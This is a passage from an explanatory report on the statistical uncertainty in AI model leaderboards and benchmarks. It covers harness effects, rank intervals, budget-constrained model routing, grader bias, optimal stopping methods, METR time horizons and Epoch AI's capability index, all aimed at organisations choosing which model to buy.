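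| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published research) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (research programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
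| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, a ranking with reliability r puts a random pair in the right order with probability ½ + arcsin(√r)/π. This probability is about 63% for models on Online-Mind2Web and 87% on CORE-Bench Hard. For systems, it is at least 92% on every benchmark. Online-Mind2Web ranks models less reliably than CORE-Bench Hard despite having nearly seven times as many tasks, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how well a benchmark ranks models.

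The table leaves out three benchmarks on which few models ran in more than one harness. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of 13 models did, and on a small version of SWE-bench Verified only two of 24 did. With so little overlap, the estimates depend mostly on the statistical assumptions. The other six benchmarks used only two or three harnesses each, and Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their claims about harnesses on single benchmarks. They also estimated how well the rankings from two harnesses would agree on the same tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard, 0.631 to 0.947, lies entirely above that, so the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real even though neither estimate is precise.

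The high figures for systems are reassuring for a buyer who will deploy exactly what the leaderboard tested, but they apply to random pairs of systems, most of which are far apart in score. They are therefore consistent with the Terminal-Bench 2.0 results, where systems adjacent in the ranking were almost never distinguishable. The figures also depend on new tasks resembling the benchmark's.

A ranking can also be reliable when the scores themselves are not, which matters if a model has to meet a safety standard. When Hardy and colleagues counted as error any shift that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, reliability fell on all nine benchmarks. On several, it stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they assumed.

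### Why more tasks stop helping

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that have n_T underneath. As n_T grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches a ceiling:

V_M / ( V_M + V_MH/n_H )

Adding tasks in the same harness doesn't remove the advantage it gives to models that suit it. Of the nine benchmarks, τ-bench Airline would gain the most from unlimited tasks, and its reliability would rise by only 0.097.

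A buyer who wants a generally capable model faces two more sources of error, because some models suit particular benchmarks and some suit particular combinations of benchmark and harness. Hardy and colleagues estimated all of these from the nine benchmarks together. Squaring their average standard deviations gives these variances, in log-odds:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models | 0.608 |
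| Model and benchmark | 0.270 |
| Model and harness | 0.130 |
| Model, benchmark and harness | 0.303 |
| Model and task | 0.774 |
| Remainder | 3.290 |

The remainder is by far the largest, but it averages out quickly. Suppose a tester uses one harness and one benchmark with 400 tasks. The error variance is

0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303 + (0.774 + 3.290)/400 = 0.713

and the reliability is 0.608/(0.608 + 0.713), or 0.460. With 4,000 tasks it would be 0.463, and with unlimited tasks 0.464. The tester would do much better to spread the original 400 attempts per model over more conditions:

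| How the tester uses 400 attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One benchmark, one harness | 0.46 |
| One benchmark, two harnesses | 0.55 |
| Nine benchmarks, one harness | 0.75 |
| Nine benchmarks, two harnesses | 0.83 |

Hardy and colleagues' own projection is similar. For the same number of tasks, reliability rises from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 on nine. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but the team estimates that 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

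A small test reproduces the overall order of models more reliably than it identifies the best one. Rankings based on 15 tasks drawn at random from each benchmark had an average Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. But the same model came first only 83% of the time, and models moved by four places on average.

Pooling helps because individual agent benchmarks agree so little. The 36 pairs of benchmarks had an average Kendall's τ of 0.22, so two benchmarks put only about 61% of model pairs in the same order on average. The lowest value was −0.40, between AssistantBench and the small version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhu found much closer agreement on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where every model runs in the same harness. Different harnesses may explain part of the contrast, and so may the small number of tasks in several of the nine benchmarks.

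Hardy and colleagues also checked their pooled ranking against four benchmarks that weren't used in the estimate, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the full SWE-bench Verified. Its average τ with them was 0.79 (about 89% of model pairs in the same order), compared with 0.46 for a simple average of scores. This is encouraging evidence that a ranking can carry over to new tasks, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and the advantage over the simple average wasn't statistically clear on any single benchmark.

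The pooled ranking also relies heavily on CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models better than the other eight benchmarks. Removing it lowered the estimated reliability more than removing any other benchmark. A buyer who pools benchmarks should therefore check that at least one or two of them separate the models, since adding weak ones improves the ranking much less than the formula predicts.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

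Reliability describes a whole leaderboard with one number. A buyer may instead want to know where a particular model would rank on a task that nobody has tested. Neuhof and Benjamini answer this with a rank prediction interval, which they build from the rank intervals for each tested task:

1. Find the model's best and worst possible rank on each of N tasks.
2. Sort the N best ranks, and separately sort the N worst ranks.
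3. Drop a chosen share of the extreme values, half from the top of the first list and half from the bottom of the second.
4. The interval runs from the best rank left in the first list to the worst rank left in the second.

They tried this on TabArena, a leaderboard that ranks 44 programs for making predictions from tables of data, using its 51 datasets as the tasks. They chose a share of 50%, so each interval runs from the 13th of the sorted best ranks to the 39th of the sorted worst ranks. If a new dataset comes from the same population as the 51, the interval will contain the program's true rank on that dataset at least 45% of the time, which is the 50% share minus the 5% error rate of the original rank intervals.

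That guarantee is weak for anyone about to buy a model. Raising it to 90% would mean dropping only 5% of the extremes, and with 51 datasets the interval would then run from the best rank the model could hold on any dataset to the worst. In simulations, the narrower intervals contained the true rank on new tasks about three quarters of the time, more often than guaranteed.

The width of the intervals depends mainly on how much the models' abilities vary by task. With 30 simulated models, the intervals spanned about 4 places in the ranking when abilities varied little between tasks, and about 12 when abilities varied four times as much. Increasing the number of tasks from 20 to 60 hardly narrowed them. More data would narrow a confidence interval around a model's average, but these intervals reflect variation in ability between tasks, which more data doesn't reduce.

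On TabArena, one version of nearest neighbours, an old method, scored above five other programs overall, but the prediction intervals placed every version of it at the bottom. Two of the leading programs, CatBoost and RealMLP, had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most datasets, while RealMLP's was well established on some and very uncertain on others. On a dataset about airline passengers' satisfaction, for example, RealMLP's rank interval had a width of 1 and CatBoost's a width of 6. A buyer whose work resembles a few of the tested datasets will learn more from the results on those than from the overall interval.

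Neuhof and Benjamini also applied the method to 15 older language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The models fell into several distinct groups in high school macroeconomics, but the test couldn't separate any of them in abstract algebra. They set aside ten subjects at random and built prediction intervals from the other 47. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's rank stayed steady across subjects, but the other models' ranks varied.

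In the same data, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that 27 of the 57 subjects barely distinguished the models. In each of those subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three. A buyer choosing a model for one of these subjects has little reason to follow the overall ranking, though doing so will do little harm unless the buyer's own questions are much harder than those in the test.

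### Changing the wording of the prompt

The MMLU data include 100 wordings of the prompt for every question, so Neuhof and Benjamini could compare the effect of changing the prompt with the effect of changing the subject. They calculated rank intervals twice from the same average scores, first treating the 57 subjects as a sample from a wider population of subjects, then treating the 100 wordings as a sample of possible wordings.

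Most models had a clear rank when the researchers treated the wordings as the sample, but when they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. This difference remained when they used only 57 wordings, to match the number of subjects. On this test, the choice of subjects made the ranking more uncertain than the choice of wordings did.

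This result averages over many wordings, while a hospital will probably write one prompt and use it every day. A score from one wording has ten times the standard error of an average over 100. The order of the 15 models might therefore change under the hospital's prompt, especially in the middle of the table, even though the order isn't an accident of the wordings tested. The models in the middle were so close that their rank intervals overlapped again once the researchers ignored gaps of less than 2 points.

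The multiple-choice format also limits how much a prompt can affect a model's answers. An agent's instructions can affect which tools it uses and when it stops, so we can't assume from these results that rankings of coding agents are equally stable.

### Computing resources and repaired tasks

A ranking can also change with the computing resources used to run the test. Anthropic found that resources changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points (p < 0.01), which is more than the gap between ranks 5 and 13 on that benchmark's leaderboard. If one developer ran its agent with generous resources and the others used strict limits, the agent could move from 13th place to fifth.

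Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks should need, then chose resource settings that no longer affected the scores. The new version produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output length limit, and a buyer might reasonably count those as failures. Fixed settings make the comparison between agents fairer, but a company that gives its agents less memory than the benchmark does could still see a different ranking.

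Infrastructure problems can prevent a benchmark from running in full. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that, for this reason, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, which is enough to reverse a close ranking against a model that attempted every problem. Epoch AI also says that testing the best current performance means using commercial products such as Claude Code, which makes results harder to reproduce.

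Repairing a benchmark can change scores even more. Snorkel AI compared the scores of 14 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on its corrected version, 2.1. Most scored higher on 2.1, but by different amounts, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points. A buyer who compares one model's score on 2.0 with another's on 2.1 could easily mistake the effect of the repairs for a difference in ability.

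### Which leads carry over

A wide lead is more likely than a narrow one to survive a change of conditions. Suppose a new harness typically shifts the gap between A and B by h points, and is equally likely to favour either model. As with a mismatch between the benchmark and the buyer's work, the total error is √(1.73² + h²). With a flat prior, the probability that A is still better in the new harness is:

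| A's lead on the benchmark | Same harness | h = 2 points | h = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 88% | 78% | 65% |
| 5 points | 99.8% | 97% | 83% |
| 10 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The size of h varies by benchmark and by pair of models. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 changed by 10.9 points between harnesses, so an h of 5 isn't extreme for agents. h is probably smaller for models that answer single questions without tools.

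An organisation that will use the same harness on similar work can treat the published order of systems as fairly reliable, except where scores are close. One that is building its own harness should give more weight to a ranking pooled over many benchmarks. It should also test every model within several points of the leader locally, which removes h from the calculation.

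## Does accounting for uncertainty change the choice?

The interval around A's 2-point lead didn't affect the choice when switching was free, but it could be a reason to keep B when switching cost $60,000. *Which LLM for Which Work?*, published in August 2026 by Hamed Khosravi and Xiaoming Huo of Georgia Tech, is the most direct study of how often real choices depend on uncertainty.

### Choosing a model for each kind of work

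A company doesn't have to use one model for everything. It can pay for an expensive model where that helps most and use a cheap one elsewhere. To decide, it needs what Khosravi and Huo call a quality table, with a row for each model and a column for each kind of work, or workload. Each cell holds the average result that the model would achieve on all the requests in that workload. The company then picks one model per workload to maximise

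Σ_j w_j × μ_{x(j),j}, subject to N × Σ_j w_j × p_{x(j),j} ≤ Γ

Here x(j) is the model chosen for workload j, μ is its quality on that workload, p is its price per request, w_j is the workload's share of the N requests, and Γ is the budget. Standard software solves this problem quickly, so the hard part is filling in the table.

Khosravi and Huo give each cell in the table a range instead of an exact value. The ranges define a set of tables consistent with the evidence, and an allocation is settled if it is the best one within budget under every table in the set. Although the set is infinite, they prove that solving the problem twice is enough to check this. They first solve it with the estimated table. They then lower every cell that the first solution uses to the bottom of its range, raise every other cell to the top, and solve it again. If the original allocation is still the best under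 this least favourable table, it is the best under all the others.

Suppose the hospital has a million requests a year, half of them letters to patients and half summaries of notes. A costs 12 cents per request, B costs 4 cents, and the budget is $80,000. The estimated quality table is:

| | Letters | Summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 80% | 84% |
| B | 87% | 77% | 82% |

A is better at both, but the hospital can afford it for only one. If each cell could be wrong by a point in either direction, the three affordable allocations compare as follows:

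| Letters | Summaries | Cost | Quality, estimated table | Quality, least favourable table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | $80,000 | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| A | B | $80,000 | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| B | B | $40,000 | 82.0% | 82.0% |

In the estimated table, the better allocation is B for letters and A for summaries, but the uncertainty is large enough to change that choice. In the least favourable case, those two cells fall to 86% and 79% and the other two rise to 89% and 78%, which makes the opposite allocation better by a point. The choice would be settled if each cell's range were at most 1 point wide from top to bottom, instead of 2.

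As with a ranking, only errors that affect the models differently can change the choice. A grader that favours A equally on letters and summaries affects the choice less than one whose bias varies between the two tasks, because the first two allocations each use A once. With equal bias, the choice would stay the same for a range of up to 3 points. The budget also limits the choice, since with $60,000 the hospital could afford only B for everything, regardless of measured quality.

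When the two solutions differ, the cells where they disagree are the ones to test next, because only those cells can affect the comparison. Khosravi and Huo's full method, CASE, runs the closest competing model on a random sample of the workload in those cells, updates the table and solves again. It stops when the choice is settled or the testing budget runs out.

### How often the evidence settled the choice

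Khosravi and Huo applied the two-solution test to LLMRouterBench, a collection of recorded results from many language models. They split the data at random 30 times and tried seven budgets on each split, which gave 210 cases. The test settled only one case when the range was 12.8 points and 65 when it was 2 points.

As in the hospital example, the choice was less sensitive to uncertainty when the budget was tight. When the company could spend only 1.25 times the lowest possible amount, the typical choice stayed the same across an uncertainty range of 4.6 points. At eight times the lowest amount, it stayed the same across a range of only 0.3 points, because the company could afford many more allocations.

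Khosravi and Huo measured the 12.8-point range on a log of video recommendations, KuaiRand, rather than on language model outputs. They checked how far clicks misrepresented likes for different groups of videos. They also compared the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, an older, small language model, with human votes on LMArena and found an even wider range of 33.6 points. But GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human vote only 43% of the time, and it changed its verdict in a third of cases when the two answers swapped places. The 33.6-point range also covers dozens of models, and a spread across dozens tends to be wider than the spread between two. A hospital whose doctors grade the summaries could reasonably expect a much narrower range, so the count of 65 may be the better guide for it.

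We can also infer little about confidence intervals from the count of one in 210, because the ranges cover grader error but not sampling error. A choice counts as unsettled if another allocation would be better under even one table in the set, however unlikely that table is, so an unsettled choice can still be a good one. A hospital that has to choose today should still use B for letters and A for summaries, since that has the higher expected benefit.

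Choosing the wrong model can also make little difference to quality. In one simulation, Khosravi and Huo distorted the grader's scores and removed every other bias. The resulting allocation used the wrong model on 18% of workloads but lost only 0.3 points of quality. Doubling the distortion raised those figures to 31% and 0.7 points.

### Why testing a random sample leaves grader bias in place

Many companies would fill in the quality table from their own records, which can contain two biases:

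logged score = true quality + selection bias + grader bias

score on a random sample = true quality + grader bias

Selection bias arises when requests are not assigned to models at random. Suppose A's true success rate on summaries is 80%, but the hospital's software tends to send it the easier notes, which adds 4 points, and the grader favors A's style, which adds another 3. A's score in the log is then 87%. If the hospital now runs A on randomly drawn summaries, the same grader gives it 83%. The 4-point drop is the selection bias. The 3 points from the grader's bias remain because drawing requests at random doesn't change how the grader marks them.

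Nobody can tell from these data alone whether model A is 3 points better or the grader favours it by 3 points. The hospital needs a different measure, such as whether doctors had to correct the summary.

Removing just one of the two biases can even make the choice worse. On the video data, Khosravi and Huo counted how many likes each way of choosing lost per 1,000 recommendations, compared with the best possible choice:

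| Way of choosing | Likes lost per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| CASE | 1.57 |
| Trusting the log | 1.76 |
| Keeping the most-used option | 1.94 |
| Removing all selection bias | 2.01 |

Removing all the selection bias gave the worst result because the two biases had partly cancelled out. CASE did best, but its advantage of 0.19 over the log is not much larger than the standard error of the log's result, which is 0.14.

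The gain was clearer on LLMRouterBench with an accurate grader. Testing 35% of the cells on random samples cut the loss from 5.0 points of quality to 3.4, for $2.39 in model fees. A company could have done about as well without new tests if its software had recorded the probability of sending each request to each model. Statistical methods that used those probabilities left a loss of 3.3 to 3.6 points. None of the datasets in the study had recorded the probabilities, and estimating them afterwards worked less well, so organisations that split work between models have a good reason to record them.

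### What better information was worth

Khosravi and Huo solved the same problem with three versions of the table to see how much the choice depends on it. The chosen models achieved an average quality of 48.0% with the raw log, 49.2% after correcting for selection bias, and 52.6% with the true outcomes. Cost rose from $3,109 per million requests with the raw log to $4,386 with the true outcomes, because choices based on the log included cheap models that the true outcomes would have ruled out. Using the true outcomes instead of the corrected table changed the chosen model on 59% of workloads.

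They also estimated how much money better information would save, using 150 tasks from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software work. When a model failed a task, the company had to pay a person the full fee for it. Using the best single model for every task cost $71,625. Choosing a model for each fee band by its success rate cost $70,625, only $1,000 less. Knowing in advance which model would succeed on each task would have cut the cost to $35,625.

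That last $35,000 is an upper limit, because no test can reveal how every future task will turn out. The study doesn't show how much of that money a realistic improvement in measurement would recover. A better method of assigning models wouldn't have helped, because the software had already found the best assignment for the scores it had.

A buyer comparing ways to choose a model should measure how bad the wrong choices are as well as how often they happen. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) compares methods for choosing models from past records. On summarisation, one method did best in every test of ranking the right models first or in the top three, but it had the lowest regret (the shortfall from the best choice) in only six settings. A few large mistakes accounted for most of the regret.

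### Choosing a grader for each language

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) measured how often a correction changes the model selected. Six language models graded other systems' work on the same 55 software tasks, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o had the highest average in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest in the other five. In English, GPT-4o was 36 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but in Spanish it was 11 points behind.

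Mahmood and colleagues treat such reversals as a bias to remove. For each grader and language they calculate

interaction = average for that grader in that language − grader's average − language's average + overall average

and subtract it from the scores. They then picked the top grader for each language on some of the tasks and checked the choice on the others. Without the correction, the choice matched the reference 68.5% of the time. With it, the match was 100%, so the correction changed nearly a third of the choices.

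The reference is a statistical model of the graders' own scores, not human judgement. Mahmood and colleagues calculated it by subtracting the same kind of interaction from the remaining tasks, so a high match is partly a result of the method. The graders' rank also depends on the scores they give, and a grader that gives higher scores isn't necessarily more accurate. If GPT-4o is the best grader in English, the correction would hide that.

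A separate check against human preferences used 100 items in each of seven languages. The combined verdict of five graders agreed with people 68.7% of the time before the correction and 76.6% after it. The gain of 7.9 points has an interval from 6.0 to 9.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain is in the panel's combined verdict, and doesn't show that the correction leads anyone to select a better grader.

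### Stopping when the score is precise enough

A tester can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop, and the right time depends on whether the goal is to choose between models or to measure how well each one performs. Suppose A's true rate is 84% and a rival's is 60%. About 50 questions would usually be enough to choose between them, even though each score would still have a margin of error of 10 points or more. For A and B, at 84% and 82%, the hospital could know both scores to within 2.5 points and still not know which model is better.

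Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed software called optstop for the first kind of goal, a precise score. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), the software stops collecting data when the 97% Bayesian interval around a score is less than 5 points wide, or when more data barely narrows it any further. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one question and to the benchmark as a whole. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, because a single rare success can matter a lot in a safety test.

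Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the 2,000 attempts, and the scores changed by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Much of the saving depends on planning ten attempts per question, so a buyer who asks each question once would save less.

The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass-or-fail scoring, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A cautious evaluator can begin with the shadow mode described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, in which the software runs the full test and reports how much it would have saved by stopping early.

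### Stopping when the choice is clear

A tester can compare two models' scores after each batch of questions and stop once the gap is convincing. The usual significance test isn't valid for this, because each check is another chance of a false positive. If two equally good models answer 400 questions in five batches, and the tester checks for significance at the 5% level after each batch, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is about 14%.

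*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method from clinical trials. The method uses the same stricter threshold at every look, chosen to keep the overall risk at 5%. With five looks, the gap must reach 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96. For A and B, that means a lead of 4.2 points after all 400 questions rather than 3.4, but testing can stop early if the gap reaches the threshold sooner.

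The same method works with several stopping rules. A tester can stop when one model is significantly better, when the two differ by too little to matter, when a model has clearly passed or failed a minimum standard, or when a useful gain has become unlikely. For example, if switching from B costs $60,000 and each point is worth $50,000 a year, the hospital could test whether A is at least 1.2 points better, rather than just better.

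Arviv and colleagues tried these rules on recorded results from a leaderboard of models that handle images and text:

| Purpose | Share of the benchmark used |
|---|---|
| Score one model to within 2.5 points | 20% |
| Score every model to within 2 points | 50% |
| The same, but drop models that are clearly below 60 | 30% |
| Decide whether a new model is at least 2 points better than the current one | 63% |

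The replacement decision used the most data because both models came from the top 15, where gaps are small. Pairs with gaps above 2 points usually needed no more than 40% of the benchmark.

Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The comparison favors their method, which could use all 14,400 examples when a pair was close. They didn't correct for the number of pairs, so the 5% risk applies to each comparison, not to a whole ranking.

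*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to many models compared in pairs. Its rule ends the test once the evidence that one model is better than each of the others passes a threshold, which keeps the chance of choosing the wrong model below a limit the tester sets.

### Stopping when more testing isn't worth its cost

A very close choice might take thousands of questions to settle and make little difference. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, therefore weigh the cost of each test against what it might reveal, applying the value-of-information idea one batch at a time. They give each model a Gittins index, which is the score a guaranteed alternative would need for further testing of that model to stop being worthwhile.

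If only one batch of questions is left, the index is the value of α that solves

cost of the batch = σ × [ φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z)) ], with z = (α − s) / σ

where s is the model's current estimated score and σ is how far the batch would typically move that estimate. Suppose a batch costs $5,000, the equivalent of 0.1 points of accuracy. A has an estimate of 84%, which another batch would typically move by 1 point, so its index is 84.9. A newcomer has an estimate of only 80%, but after so few questions that another batch would typically move it by 4 points. Its index is 86.3, so the tester should test the newcomer next, although it is behind.

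When many batches are left, the software works backwards from the last batch. It stops when the highest index belongs to a model that has already answered every question. If the tester has to choose sooner, the software recommends the model with the highest estimate after subtracting one standard deviation, which guards against choosing a model because of a lucky start.

Xie and colleagues tested this method on recorded answers to several benchmarks. The method often found a model with nearly the top score after using 1% to 2% of the answers needed for a full test, and its stopping rule typically ended the test at 1% to 10%. For GSM8K, with 122 combinations of model and settings and 1,000 questions, 2% is about 20 answers per combination.

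Most of the saving comes from abandoning weak candidates early, so a hospital that has already narrowed its list to A and B would save much less. The best-performing version started from average scores on the same benchmarks, which a buyer wouldn't have for a new test. Xie and colleagues measured regret against the full benchmark score, so the method finds the model that scores highest on those particular questions, and that model's lead may be luck. The mathematical guarantee assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the tester finishes testing a model before choosing it, and it doesn't limit the chance of picking the wrong model.

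Other methods make each test more informative. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) describes a method that uses the pattern of results so far to predict a model's answers to questions it has not yet been asked, then corrects for errors in those predictions. To find the best model 95% of the time, the method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than an established alternative.

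When human grading is the main expense, the tester can choose which questions to grade. The method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer graded questions than the strongest competing method, depending on the dataset. But on 6 of the 23 datasets, a simpler method did better when few questions had been graded, which matters to a buyer who can pay for only a few grades. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) reports regret 1.9 to 2.5 times lower than the best competing method's for the same amount of grading.

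### Whether people shown intervals choose better

All these methods assume that someone does the calculation. A person who sees "84% ± 3.6" on a leaderboard might use the margin well or badly, and there appears to be no published experiment comparing how people choose between AI models with and without such margins. Experiments on other kinds of decisions would be only indirect evidence, since a model buyer can often run more tests or switch later.

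Seeing an interval could plausibly lead a buyer to a better or a worse choice. Suppose B costs $90,000 a year less than A. A buyer who takes A's 2-point lead at face value thinks A is worth $100,000 a year more and picks it. With the prior from the expected-benefit calculation, A's advantage is worth only about $57,000 a year, so a buyer who understood the uncertainty would pick B and be about $33,000 a year better off on average. But if the two cost the same, a buyer who sees overlapping intervals might decide that the models are equal and toss a coin. With a flat prior, tossing a coin gives up an expected $50,000 a year compared with picking A.

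Existing studies describe how people use leaderboards but don't test whether they choose well. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox*. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted. One said 90% of choices came from recommendations. Those who used rankings mostly distrusted them but treated them as a rough guide. When asked what was missing, seven of the eight said cost, which was the most common answer.

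The team recruited eight researchers through one university department and personal contacts, so the sample can't represent corporate buyers. Still, an interval can help people who never look at the table only if it affects the advice they get from those who do.

In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), participants used an interactive leaderboard to rank models on the kinds of question that mattered to them. One participant, who had thought Claude Opus was the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better in the chosen categories. Another felt more confident after reading examples of the answers, but feeling more confident doesn't make a choice more accurate. Scores for narrow categories are also based on fewer votes, so the rankings that feel most relevant may be the least certain.

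A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give buyers the same scores and prices, show intervals to a random half, and compare the regret of their choices on tasks where the true results are known. They could also add a third group that sees the interval on the gap between two models, which is closer to what a buyer needs than a separate interval for each model.

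## What leaderboards, developers and public bodies now report

Only 16% of the benchmark papers in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, but METR, Epoch AI and Arena, which buyers consult, now report an interval with each result. These intervals account for different sources of error, so a narrow interval from one publisher isn't necessarily better evidence than a wide interval from another.

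### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how long a task an agent can handle instead of a percentage of right answers. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff choose a suitable harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger set. They fit this curve to the results:

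p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, the 80% horizon is 80 minutes if β is 1 and 20 minutes if β is 0.5.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, so it accounts for the choice of tasks, the similarity between them and run-to-run variation. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times after METR enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours.

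In a March analysis, METR (2026) estimated the effect of several choices that the interval doesn't cover:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |

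METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval does include that.

The human times are a weak point because METR had measured them for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would matter a lot to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent can do a four-hour job, but much less to one comparing two agents, because both horizons would move in the same direction.

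The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A buyer comparing two models needs more than METR's separate intervals. GPT-5's interval, 117 to 480 minutes, overlaps heavily with that of Opus 4.5, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison would be more precise. METR made a paired comparison when it moved to new testing software. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes (49 to 171) in the old software and 78 minutes (39 to 150) in the new. Although the intervals are nearly the same, a paired test of the task scores found that o3 did significantly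 better in the old software. METR publishes its data, so a buyer can run the same kind of test on two models.

An agent's time horizon doesn't show which tasks it can do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 228 tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

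### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−α(C − D)) )

Epoch AI jointly estimates a model's capability (C), a benchmark's difficulty (D) and how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty (α). It publishes a 90% Bayesian interval for C. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch AI uses this method because it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

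The calculation uses each model's benchmark scores, not its answers to individual questions. It estimates how much scores on each benchmark typically differ from the curve. That spread can include luck with the questions, run-to-run variation, differences in harness and a model's particular strengths, which the calculation can't separate. It also assumes that deviations on different benchmarks are unrelated. If a developer tuned a model to do well on benchmarks in general, the interval wouldn't account for the resulting bias.

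Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's figures for models released in 2024 and 2025, o3 scored 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

In the running example, A scores 84% and B scores 82%. That gap would correspond to 1.8 index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, such as WeirdML, and to 0.7 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both differences are smaller than the width of o3's interval, so the index is better suited to drawing up a shortlist than to choosing between models with similar scores.

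### What developers' scores depend on

Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, match those of independent testers, according to Epoch AI. But developers don't all run the test the same way. Two sets of evaluation code from OpenAI use different instructions, and their default temperatures are 0.5 and 1.0. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, those differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. Testers usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, so a buyer should check how many runs a developer averaged.

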